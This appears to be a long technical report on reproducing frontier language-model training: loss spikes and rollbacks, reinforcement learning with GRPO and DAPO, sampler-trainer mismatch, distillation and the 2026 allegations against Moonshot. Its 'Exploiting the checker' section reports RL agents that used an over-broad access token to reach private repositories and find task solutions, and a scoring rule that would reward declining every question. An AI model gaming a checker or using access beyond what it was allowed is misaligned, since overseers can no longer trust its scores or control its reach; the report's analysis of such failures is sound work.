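The level the loss returns to can thus matter more than the height of the spike. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports similar "irreversible steps" in models trained on molecules. Training continued after such a step, but the model never converged. A team watching only for tall spikes could have spent the rest of its budget on a run that had already failed.

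Marin tried two repairs from the checkpoint at step 80,000 without changing the architecture. Rebuilding the optimizer's stored averages kept the run steady for a few thousand steps, but then the spikes returned. Switching to the Muon optimizer delayed the spikes slightly, but the loss eventually began to climb. The engineers then added query-key normalisation to the existing network and raised the learning rate again from near zero over 1,000 steps. The loss was higher at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes stopped.

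That change preserved most of the benefit of training on the first 2.7 trillion tokens, and the model recovered in roughly 300 steps. Because it worked after a new optimizer and rebuilt averages had failed, the weakness was probably in the attention layers. However, this is only one run, and Marin's 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had been stable without the normalisation.

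The K2 flagship may have benefited from a change of recipe as well. Rollbacks fell from 13.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 steps after the data mixture was changed and the optimizer restarted between its two phases. Because both changes came at once, no one can tell which helped, or whether the run would have become more stable anyway.

### Signals and a decision rule

No single signal is both early and reliable.

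| Signal | What it measures | How early it warns | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss z-score above 5 | Distance of the loss from its recent median | Not at all: it registers the spike itself | Many, since most spikes pass within a few steps |
| Width of the spike | How long the loss stays high | After about ten steps | Changes of data, batch size or learning rate |
| Loss level after the spike | Whether the run returns to its old path | Only afterwards | Shifts in the training text |
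| Held-out loss | Error on text outside the training data | At the next test | Few from the order of the training text |
| Gradient norm | Size of the correction that a batch calls for | Ten steps at most | Probably most alarms |
| Update norm | How far the weights actually move | Before the gradient norm, according to Marin | Not measured |
| Largest attention logit | How strongly attention fixes on one token | Before the loss diverges, in small models | Safe limits vary, and normalisation makes the test useless |
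| Rounding error in the output logits | Precision lost in the last layer | While the loss still looks normal, in small models | Not measured |
| Largest or smallest expert output, divided by the median | Runaway or dead experts | While the loss still looks normal | Not measured |
| Repeated failure at one step | Whether the trouble survives a restart | After two or three replays | Few, if the hardware is sound |

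The rule below combines these teams' practice with the arithmetic above. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the exact limits are judgement calls.

| Action | When to take it |
|---|---|
| Continue | The loss returns to its old level within about ten steps, or held-out loss shows that only the text has changed |
| Resume from the latest checkpoint | The job crashes, or the loss stays high for more than about ten steps for the first time |
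| Roll back further | Two replays fail within a few steps of the same point; double the distance after each further failure |
| Change the recipe | Deeper rollbacks fail, the loss settles at a higher level, or an internal measure keeps climbing after every restart |
| Abandon the run | Changed recipes also fail from several older checkpoints, or finishing would cost more than starting again |

The last comparison depends on how much work survives. Suppose a run of T steps has R steps left, and a share f of the steps that the cluster computes ends up in the final model. Finishing then takes R/f steps of computing, while a new run without any rollbacks takes T. Starting again is cheaper only if

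$$f < \frac{R}{T}.$$

At step 200,000 of 450,000, the K2 flagship had 56% of its steps left, so starting again would have made sense only if the team expected to discard more than 44% of the steps it ran from then on. A run that is 90% complete is worth finishing even if eight in nine of the remaining steps are wasted, provided the finished model is still good. The formula overstates the case for starting again because it ignores the rollbacks a new run will probably have. It also leaves out Marin's option of keeping the weights and changing the design, which a team should try before it gives up a long run.

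## Reproducing the reinforcement-learning stage

A model that has only been pre-trained can continue a text but does poorly on long problems. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DAPO* that Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, solved almost none of the questions in a hard mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and half of them afterwards. Reasoning models get much of their ability from this stage. Replicators with little money can also afford to attempt it, because they can start from downloaded weights and skip pre-training.

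### Learning from a group of answers

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a checker scores each one. For mathematics, the checker can be a short program that compares the final number with the known solution. The optimizer then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. How hard it pushes depends on the answer's advantage,

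$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where r_i is the reward for answer i in a group of G. Suppose that the correct number is 19 and the model writes four answers:

| Final number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 21 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 21 | 0 | −0.58 |

With one correct answer out of four, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73. If three answers had been correct, each would have got 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A rare correct answer to a hard problem therefore moves the weights more than a correct answer to an easy one. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

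Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so when a solution is wrong, training makes its correct first half less likely along with the later mistake. Only averaging over many answers separates the correct steps from the mistake.

Generating answers takes a long time, so teams often make several updates from one batch. Clipping keeps these updates from going too far. Once a token's probability has changed by a set share, usually 20%, in the direction the advantage favours, changing it further no longer improves the training objective. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), clips the same way but compares each answer with a second network's prediction instead of the group's average. The team has to train that network too and keep it in memory.

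### The attempts to reproduce o1 and R1

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024 without disclosing how it had trained it, so anyone trying to copy it had to work out the method themselves. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 named the algorithm and described R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model. DeepSeek also applied this method to Qwen2.5-32B, and the resulting model scored 47% on AIME 2024, an American math competition for strong high-school students. This gave replicators a published score to compare against and a starting model that anyone could download.

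That same month Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, started Open-R1, which it described as a fully open reproduction of R1. The project produced a mathematics dataset that another replication project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, later used as a source of training problems.

Yu and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, began with plain GRPO and got 30%, far below DeepSeek's 47%. They then added five changes one after another:

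| Change | What it does | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | – | 30 | – |
| Overlong filtering | Leaves answers that hit the length limit out of the update | 36 | +6 |
| Clip-Higher | Raises the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% | 38 | +2 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Deducts more and more from answers beyond 16,384 tokens | 41 | +3 |
| Token-level loss | Weights every token equally, instead of every answer | 42 | +1 |
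| Dynamic sampling | Replaces groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong | 50 | +8 |

Two of the changes deal with answers that are cut off at the length limit. The plain version scored these answers as wrong, so the model could lose reward for sound reasoning that was merely long. With the gradual deduction, which reaches its maximum at 20,480 tokens, a correct answer of 18,432 tokens keeps half its reward.

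Dynamic sampling becomes more important as the model improves. A model that solves a problem 99% of the time gets all sixteen answers in a group right about 85% of the time. Without dynamic sampling, those groups would take up places in the batch but not change the weights.

Yu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's report left out critical details. Their results show that plain GRPO wasn't enough in their set-up, but the five changes are their own solutions, and DeepSeek may have used others. The gain from each change also depends on the order in which they were added, so dynamic sampling might have added less than eight points if it had come first.

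Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from the same model in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used plain PPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and report beating DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run on AIME 2024 and two other tests in a tenth of the training steps.

The two recipes differ less than these accounts suggest. Hu and colleagues updated the model only once per batch, when no probability had moved yet, so the clipping limit that Yu and colleagues raised would hardly ever have applied. Before training, they also removed problems that a model always failed or nearly always solved, which partly serves the same purpose as dynamic sampling. They had about 129,000 problems, compared with 17,000 for Yu and colleagues. When they used smaller academic datasets, their scores soon stopped improving.

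Later practice supports some of the DAPO changes more than others. For the reinforcement learning in *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team adopted dynamic sampling and excluded truncated answers from updates, the two changes with the largest measured gains. It rejected the token-level loss and instead gave every attempt equal weight, so that very long attempts could not dominate an update. DeepSeek still used GRPO to train the specialist models for V4. *Ring-Zero* (2026) extends the R1-Zero approach to a trillion parameters.

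None of this amounts to a reproduction of R1 itself. Both teams matched a smaller experiment that DeepSeek had run on somebody else's model.

### How much of the gain is real

The margin over DeepSeek is small. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the three points between 47% and 50% amount to about one question. Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each question, which removes most of the chance variation in individual answers but not the variation from the training run or the choice of questions. The questions had also been public for months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the model's training text may have included them.

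The larger doubt is whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only makes the model use what it already has more reliably. Yue and colleagues (2025) ask this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Yu and colleagues suggest that it does add ability, because their model hardly ever checked its own steps early in training but did so later. However, a small sample could easily miss a habit that appears in one answer in a thousand, so the model may have had this one from the start.

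A better test is to let the model try each task many times. If training only improves reliability, the share of tasks solved on the first attempt (pass@1) should rise, while the share solved at least once in many attempts should not. *K2-Horizon* gives both for an expert trained on office work:

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved on one attempt | 73.3% | 89.3% | 16.0 points |
| Solved at least once in 32 attempts | 90.7% | 98.1% | 7.4 points |

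The K2 Team concludes that improved reliability accounts for most of the gain, though the model also solved some tasks it had failed 32 times before. These were training tasks, and some may not have been beyond the original model, since a model that solves a task once in 500 attempts would usually fail it 32 times in a row. This makes the choice of base model important for a replicator. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero both started from Qwen2.5, so neither shows that its recipe would work as well on a weaker model.

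The scoring method can also make a model appear to improve. The K2 Team deducted points from the office-work expert for malformed tool requests. The expert's score rose by 21.3 points with these deductions but by only 11.0 without them, so about half of the gain came from avoiding penalties. For the search expert, the team left out attempts that ran over the length limit, and the score rose from 55.4% to 61.8%. But the share of such attempts grew from 14.3% to 22.4%, and if they count as failures, the score rose only from 47.6% to 47.9%. On BrowseComp, a separate test of web research, this expert improved by 3.3 points.

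### Loss of variety

Group-relative training needs answers that differ. Researchers measure variety by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j,$$

averaged over the tokens it generates. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and one between tokens at 99% and 1% has 0.06. In entropy collapse, the average falls quickly, the answers in a group become almost identical, and their rewards become identical too. The advantages are then zero, and the model stops learning before it has explored other approaches.

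Ordinary clipping contributes to entropy collapse. With a 20% limit, a token at 1% probability can rise only to 1.2% before clipping stops the increase, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Tokens that are already likely therefore gain probability more easily than rare ones. Raising the upper limit to 28% lets the rare token rise slightly further, to 1.28%, and in Yu and colleagues' runs this was enough to keep entropy from collapsing. They left the lower limit unchanged because a looser one would let the optimizer push unlikely tokens to zero.

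Entropy also collapsed in the smallest K2 model (0.9 billion parameters) before the team began alternating mathematics with coding. Its scores fell too, but its mathematics scores improved again after the first round of coding. For the flagship's search and office-work experts, the team added a small entropy bonus to the training objective.

Yu and colleagues associate very high entropy with gibberish and repetition, and they got their best results when entropy rose slowly.

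### Mismatch between sampling and training software

Most teams use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute the updates. Both hold the same weights, but their rounding errors differ, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The ratio between them,

$$\rho = \frac{p_{\text{trainer}}}{p_{\text{sampler}}},$$

should be 1. When it isn't, the optimizer learns from answers that the model, as the trainer computes it, would not have written so often. In a mixture of experts the gap is wider, because the two programs may send a token to different experts.

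The sampler and the trainer can give an individual token very different probabilities. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles several kinds of media as tokens, describes tokens to which the sampler gave a probability above 40% and the trainer only about 1%. The other tokens in the same answer differed by about 0.1 percentage points on average. A single token with such a large gap was often enough to make the whole answer collapse.

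Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, studied how the mismatch grows. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on the DAPO mathematics problems using 32 A100 chips. At each step, the model generated 16 answers of up to 8,000 tokens for each of 128 problems, and they updated it four times. They measured the mismatch as the standard deviation of ρ over all tokens in a step.

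In an ordinary GRPO run it rose from 0.014 to 0.027. This looks harmless, but errors accumulate along an answer. If the errors were independent, a deviation of 0.014 per token would put the probability of an 8,000-token answer off by a factor of

$$e^{0.014\sqrt{8000}} \approx 3.5,$$

and a deviation of 0.027 by a factor of about 11.

Rounding alone doesn't explain why the mismatch grows, since both programs receive the same new weights at every step. Dong and colleagues argue that a consistent bias in how much each token counts in effect adds a second objective alongside correct answers, and that optimizing for it leads to weights for which the two programs differ more. They tested this by altering stable runs. Making tokens with a probability below 10% count 20% more made the mismatch grow, but random changes of about the same size, with no consistent direction, did not.

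The mismatch was also the earliest warning sign in these experiments. It had risen noticeably while entropy and the gradient norm still looked normal, and all three became abnormal later. This order was seen in runs with deliberately distorted weights, so it may differ when a run fails by itself. In a dense model with 7 billion parameters, the mismatch rose by only 2%, compared with 88% in the mixture of experts over the same number of updates. Dong and colleagues add that other mechanisms may also cause collapse.

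Other work from 2026 supports the link between mismatch and collapse, but not the use of mismatch as an early warning. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained dense Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the mismatch rose sharply at about step 300, just as accuracy collapsed. Answer length had changed earlier, jumping from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. In *LongCat-Next*, too, the mismatch rose together with entropy and the gradient norm. These results don't directly contradict Dong and colleagues, who used a different measure and a mixture-of-experts model, but a team training a dense model shouldn't rely on the mismatch alone.

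A change in answer length can also be a false alarm. Around step 680 of one Open-Reasoner-Zero run, answers suddenly became longer and the reward rose faster.

The remedies work at different points:

| Remedy | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matching kernels | Both programs produce identical results, bit for bit | In use for DeepSeek-V4 |
| Matching routes | The trainer sends each token to the experts that the sampler chose | A published method that Dong and colleagues cite |
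| Weighting by ρ | Tokens that the sampler overrated count for less, and a cap limits the weight of the rest | In use for the K2 flagship; slowed the growth for Dong and colleagues |
| Clipping whole answers | The limit applies to an answer's probability, not to each token's | No abnormal growth in Dong and colleagues' runs |
| Strict filtering | Answers with extreme tokens never reach the trainer | Prevented collapse in *LongCat-Next*, where other fixes delayed it by a few steps |
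| Lower learning rate | Smaller updates keep the mismatch from growing | Stabilised both models in *Beyond Precision* |

Matching kernels prevent the rounding difference, but they require specially written software that keeps the result for one text from depending on which other texts the chip processes at the same time. A small group would find it easier to weight by ρ or lower the learning rate.

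In *Beyond Precision*, most versions of weighting by ρ delayed the collapse but made it worse, and only a capped weight for each token prevented it. The researchers had more success halving the learning rate at a fixed interval until it reached a tenth of its starting value. They set the interval at 1.8 times the step at which answers suddenly lengthened, which put the first cut at step 204 for the smaller model and step 160 for the larger. They chose the factor of 1.8 by trial on these two models, so it may not suit others.

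At large scale, the sampler may also use old weights. To keep its chips busy, the K2 Team let some expert models generate answers continuously while the trainer updated the model. The team capped ρ at 2 and discarded any answer containing a token generated by weights more than five updates old. The flagship completed its training this way, but the team doesn't report a comparison run without these limits.

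### Exploiting the checker

Reinforcement learning makes any behavior that earns reward more likely, including behavior that exploits mistakes in the checker. The K2 Team gave its agents a GitHub access token so that they could download software more often. The token also accidentally gave them access to the team's private repositories, where agents found the solutions to their tasks. A checker that checks only the result would have rewarded this.

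A scoring rule can invite a shortcut without containing a bug. The K2 flagship's instruction-following expert trained partly on factual questions, half of which it was supposed to decline. Declining earned 1 point on those and 0.25 on the rest, so a model that declined everything would have averaged

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.625,$$

more than the 0.5 available to a model that answered every question and got every answerable one right. The expert doesn't seem to have taken this shortcut. On a separate test of factual knowledge, it gave fewer false answers than before and slightly more correct ones.

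Simple checkers leave less room for exploitation. Hu and colleagues rewarded only the final answer and left out proofs and multiple-choice questions because their program couldn't check those reliably. Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer was 11 − 2√6, for example, the rewritten problem gives the form k − m√n and requires the sum k + m + n, which is 19. The checker is then less likely to reject a correct answer because of its format.

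Checkers can also penalize a model for failures it didn't cause. If a sandbox crashes and the software records a zero, a good attempt gets a negative advantage whenever others in its group succeed. The K2 Team discarded the whole group when a sandbox crashed. Crashes were more common in long attempts with many tool calls, so keeping only the attempts that didn't crash would have skewed the group's average.

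### What to monitor

The pre-training loss has no close equivalent here, because the model generates its own training text and the reward depends on the checker. Yu and colleagues found that the final reward on training problems often had little to do with accuracy on held-out ones. A team therefore has to read several measures together:

| Reading | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls quickly | The answers are losing their variety | Raise the upper clipping limit, add an entropy bonus or alternate with other tasks |
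| Entropy jumps | Gibberish, repetition or a growing mismatch | Read samples, then check the mismatch token by token |
| More groups have identical rewards | The problems have become too easy, or are too hard | Replace those groups and add problems of suitable difficulty |
| Answers suddenly become much longer | Possible collapse within a few hundred steps, or real progress | Check held-out accuracy and prepare to lower the learning rate |
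| The mismatch rises steadily | Early instability, especially in a mixture of experts | Weight by ρ, match the routes or lower the learning rate |
| A few tokens have extreme mismatches | Numerical errors in the sampled text | Filter out those answers |
| More answers hit the length limit | The model is running out of room | Raise the limit or penalise length, and count these answers in reported scores |
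| Reward rises but held-out accuracy doesn't | Overfitting or an exploited checker | Read the highest-scoring answers and repair the checker before continuing |

Rollbacks are less useful here than in pre-training. Dong and colleagues found that neither restarting from an earlier checkpoint nor using different batches prevented the collapse, so a team that rolls back should also change the setting it suspects caused the problem. Safe levels differ between models, and the best reference is the run's own first few dozen steps.

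## Training on another model's outputs

Reinforcement learning needs a reliable checker and a huge number of attempts, many of them wrong. Distillation avoids much of that work because the teacher model supplies good answers. It is usually the cheapest way to build a model with abilities similar to the teacher's, though a lot depends on how much outsiders can see of the teacher.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

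A student model can learn from the teacher model's probabilities, its written answers, or its grades on the student's own attempts. The teacher can grade in two ways, each requiring different access to the teacher.

| What the teacher supplies | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Its probability for every possible next token | The weights, or a service that returns probabilities |
| Written answers | Paid access |
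| A score for each token of the student's attempt | The weights, or a service that scores supplied text |
| One grade for the student's whole attempt | Paid access |

Probabilities carry more information than text. Suppose the teacher gives the next word a 70% chance of being "large", 20% of being "big" and 10% of being "huge", while the student gives 50%, 30% and 20%. Training reduces the gap

$$D = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

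where p is the teacher's probability for token j and q the student's. Here D is 0.085 nats, and it reaches zero when the two sets match. Someone who saw only the teacher's text would have to sample the same position about a hundred times to estimate the 10% to within three percentage points or so. The simple version of this method also needs a teacher and student that split text into the same tokens.

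Training on a teacher model's written answers is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Its weakness is that the student is trained only on the teacher's path through a problem, so it gets little practice at recovering when it leaves that path. If the student has a 1% chance of leaving the path at each step, only about 13% of its 200-step solutions will follow it throughout.

When another model grades a student model's attempts, the student learns from its own mistakes. Scoring each token gives more precise feedback than group-relative training, which gives each attempt a single grade. However, any capable model can provide that single grade. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek had Claude mark answers against a scoring guide and used it as the reward model for reinforcement learning.

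### What carries over

Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters judged the copies competitive with ChatGPT. But on tasks that the data barely covered, the copies closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. They learned ChatGPT's style far better than its factual accuracy, and the researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation.

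A student model can copy more from a reasoning model because the answers include long worked solutions, which show a method as well as a tone. For its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, prepared largely with R1, and used no reinforcement learning on those models. The scores below are for AIME 2024.

| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
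| R1 | The teacher | 79.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Distillation | 72.6% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Distillation | 55.5% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Distillation | 28.9% |

With the same 32-billion-parameter base, the distilled model beat the one trained by trial and error by about 26 points in mathematics. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, it led by only seven points (62.1% against 55.0%). R1 itself scored 71.5%. Worked solutions therefore seem to transfer mathematical method more readily than specialist knowledge. The students' mathematics scores ranged from 28.9% to 72.6% even though they all learned from the same teacher, so much also depends on the student model.

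The cost is small. If each of the 800,000 examples were 10,000 tokens long, they would contain 8 billion tokens. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable, so generating them at that price would cost $400,000. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 1,100 chip-hours, or $2,200 at the rate of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. The student's developer doesn't pay for developing the teacher, which cost vastly more.

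In its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba compared two ways to further train an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from written answers. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was distillation in which a larger Qwen3 model graded the smaller model's output token by token. The smaller model initially scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 chip-hours. The share of questions it solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0% with reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3% with distillation. Alibaba takes this as a sign that distillation can add ability and not just reliability, although the difference is one question out of 30. Alibaba owned the larger model's weights, so an outsider with only paid access to a closed model may be unable to use this method.

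The K2 Team applied the same idea to pre-training, but used open-weight models as teachers. Buying its 10 trillion synthetic tokens from Fable at $50 per million would cost $500 million. At list prices, distilling the best closed models is therefore practical mainly in post-training.

### What the American companies allege

Anthropic calls training on a model's outputs legitimate and says leading developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. It objects to competitors who distil its models covertly and against its terms of use. Training on competitors' outputs extends beyond China. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models.

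Anthropic published the most detailed figures in February 2026 and again in September, in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The September counts below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). An exchange is a request and Claude's response.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
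| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | over 3.4 million, June and July |

OpenAI has made similar claims but has given fewer figures. In early 2025 it said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and DeepSeek was among the companies it investigated. More recently it reported stopping an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning. It linked part of that activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

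Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, in some cases after other companies had seen the same activity. Only Anthropic has access to the logs. It also competes with the accused firms and advocates export controls, which it says the findings support. The counts may still be right, but no independent party has publicly confirmed them.

Even an accurate count of requests doesn't show what a company did with the answers. About 300,000 of Moonshot's exchanges, made over ten days, were requests from its own customers that it allegedly passed to Claude. Moonshot could have trained on the answers or used them only to reply to those customers. Anthropic's evidence is strongest for MiniMax, because Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training and matched the timing to the company's public product plans.

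US security agencies have gone further than the companies. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese developers in a joint advisory on distillation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies say distillation is a core part of several of these firms' strategies and has narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models.

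The advisory also disputes DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). The objection is fair, but the size of the correction depends on which costs are counted. Even at Fable's price, ten billion tokens would cost $500,000, less than a tenth of the reported figure. The correction becomes very large only if it includes part of what the American companies spent developing the teacher models.

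### The accusation over Kimi K3

Beijing-based Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks and trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes him as saying that ordinary distillation plays a vital role in open innovation, but that covert distillation on an industrial scale is unacceptable.

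Kratsios did not publish the information. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence. The September advisory repeated the claim and said Moonshot had taken "significant" data from Fable. Two parts of the US government have now made the allegation, but they may be relying on the same information.

Moonshot had answered the rumours a day before Kratsios's post. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) quotes Huang Zhenxin, head of Moonshot's enterprise business, as saying that K3's gains came from original architectural changes, not from copying an existing model. He cited a new attention design, a new way of passing information between layers and an optimizer that, he said, gets as much from 20 trillion tokens as others get from 40 trillion. Moonshot also claims its structural changes made K3 scale about 2.5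 times as efficiently as K2.

Outsiders with the weights can check that the new architecture exists, but they can't verify the efficiency gains without costly training runs. A new architecture also doesn't rule out distillation, since a company can design its own network and then fine-tune it on the outputs of another company's model.

Timing is the main reason for doubt. Raschka's lag figures put Fable 5's release on 9 June, 37 days before K3's debut. The Hindustan Times reports that a US government restriction made Fable unavailable worldwide for three weeks. If all three weeks fell within those 37 days, Moonshot had about 16 days of access. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, notes that some experts for this reason doubt Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claims that Moonshot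 was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May.

A short window rules out a large role for Fable in pre-training, but not in the last stage of post-training. The K2 Team needed only about two weeks to post-train its flagship, though K3 is more than seven times as large. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company with a collection system already running could therefore have gathered useful outputs and trained on them within two weeks.

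The other public evidence is K3's own answers. According to The Insider, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of them. This suggests that text written by Claude reached the training data. It doesn't show that the text came from Fable, because earlier Claude models use the same name, or that its use was intentional, because Claude's answers are widespread on the web. K3's weights were not yet public, so Greenblatt may have tested it through Moonshot's own service. If he did, and Moonshot was passing some requests to Claude at the time, as Anthropic alleges, a few of the answers may have come from Claude itself.

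The claim that Moonshot used Claude heavily is therefore a detailed allegation by the company that holds the logs. Moonshot may have distilled Fable for K3, but nobody has shown this publicly.

### How much distillation could explain

If each of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot yielded 10,000 tokens, the total would be 230 billion tokens. That is about 1% of the 20 trillion that Huang Zhenxin mentions, far too little to replace pre-training. But there are nearly thirty times as many exchanges as there were examples in the set DeepSeek used to distil R1, so they would be more than enough to shape how a finished model reasons, writes code and uses tools. Anthropic says Moonshot was after these abilities.

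In most published accounts that identify the Claude model Moonshot used, it is Opus, yet K3 beats Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. Imitating Opus alone probably would not produce those results, so the difference must come from Fable, another teacher model or Moonshot's own work. According to 李, Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticized Moonshot's open release, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

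In the R1 results, a good teacher added 26 points in mathematics on the same base model, and a stronger base added even more. If the same holds for K3, distillation could explain a large part of its gains on particular skills and some of the speed, while the underlying model had to come from Moonshot's own pre-training. Distillation's actual share is unknown because no one has trained a version of K3 without Claude's outputs.

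### Sanctions, safeguards and chips

The day before Kratsios's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would consider sanctions and trade blacklisting for foreign companies whose conduct amounted to intellectual-property theft. Neither The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, from late November, nor VOA's report of 3 December mentions any sanction or court ruling over distillation. The rule that took effect on 19 November instead restricts Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced computing power in overseas data centres.

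So far the companies have done most of the enforcement. The September advisory encourages them to secretly give suspected distillers altered answers or a weaker model. This makes the outputs less useful for training, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse service and might never find out. The practice could also mislead researchers who use a closed model as the benchmark for a copy.

The safeguards offer an indirect test of how much distillation matters. Anonymous sources familiar with the companies told Reuters (via The Business Times) that the safeguards had slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot and had partly delayed Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5. One said Moonshot had switched to Google's and Meta's models as teachers. The chip restrictions arrived at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the safeguards. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told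 VOA that he expects the safeguards to slow post-training for intermediate releases first, and limits on computing power to hinder the large pre-training runs behind new flagships.

Moonshot's published scores show little sign of a slowdown yet. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed frontier by about a month less at its November release than K3 had at its own. Moonshot may have collected its training data before the safeguards tightened, so Kimi K4, which one source expects around mid-2027, will be a better test of their effect.

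## Checking whether the copy matches the original in ability and behaviour

Anyone who builds or pays for a copy needs to know whether it can do what the original does and whether it behaves the same way. These questions need separate tests, because a test of ability reveals little about behaviour. Benchmark scores are the usual evidence that a copy has caught up with the original, and the copy's developer typically measures them.

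### How a copy can look equal

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests leading American and Chinese models. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. CAISI (2026) ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and found it closer to GPT-5, then about eight months old. That lag is also longer than the two to six months in the measurements described earlier, although CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while those measurements compare open models with closed ones.

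The choice of tests explains part of the difference. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks for its own report, whereas CAISI committed to its list in advance. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96% to 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%, too close to the maximum for these tests to distinguish the two models. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

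To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from school testing, item response theory. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}},$$

and finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

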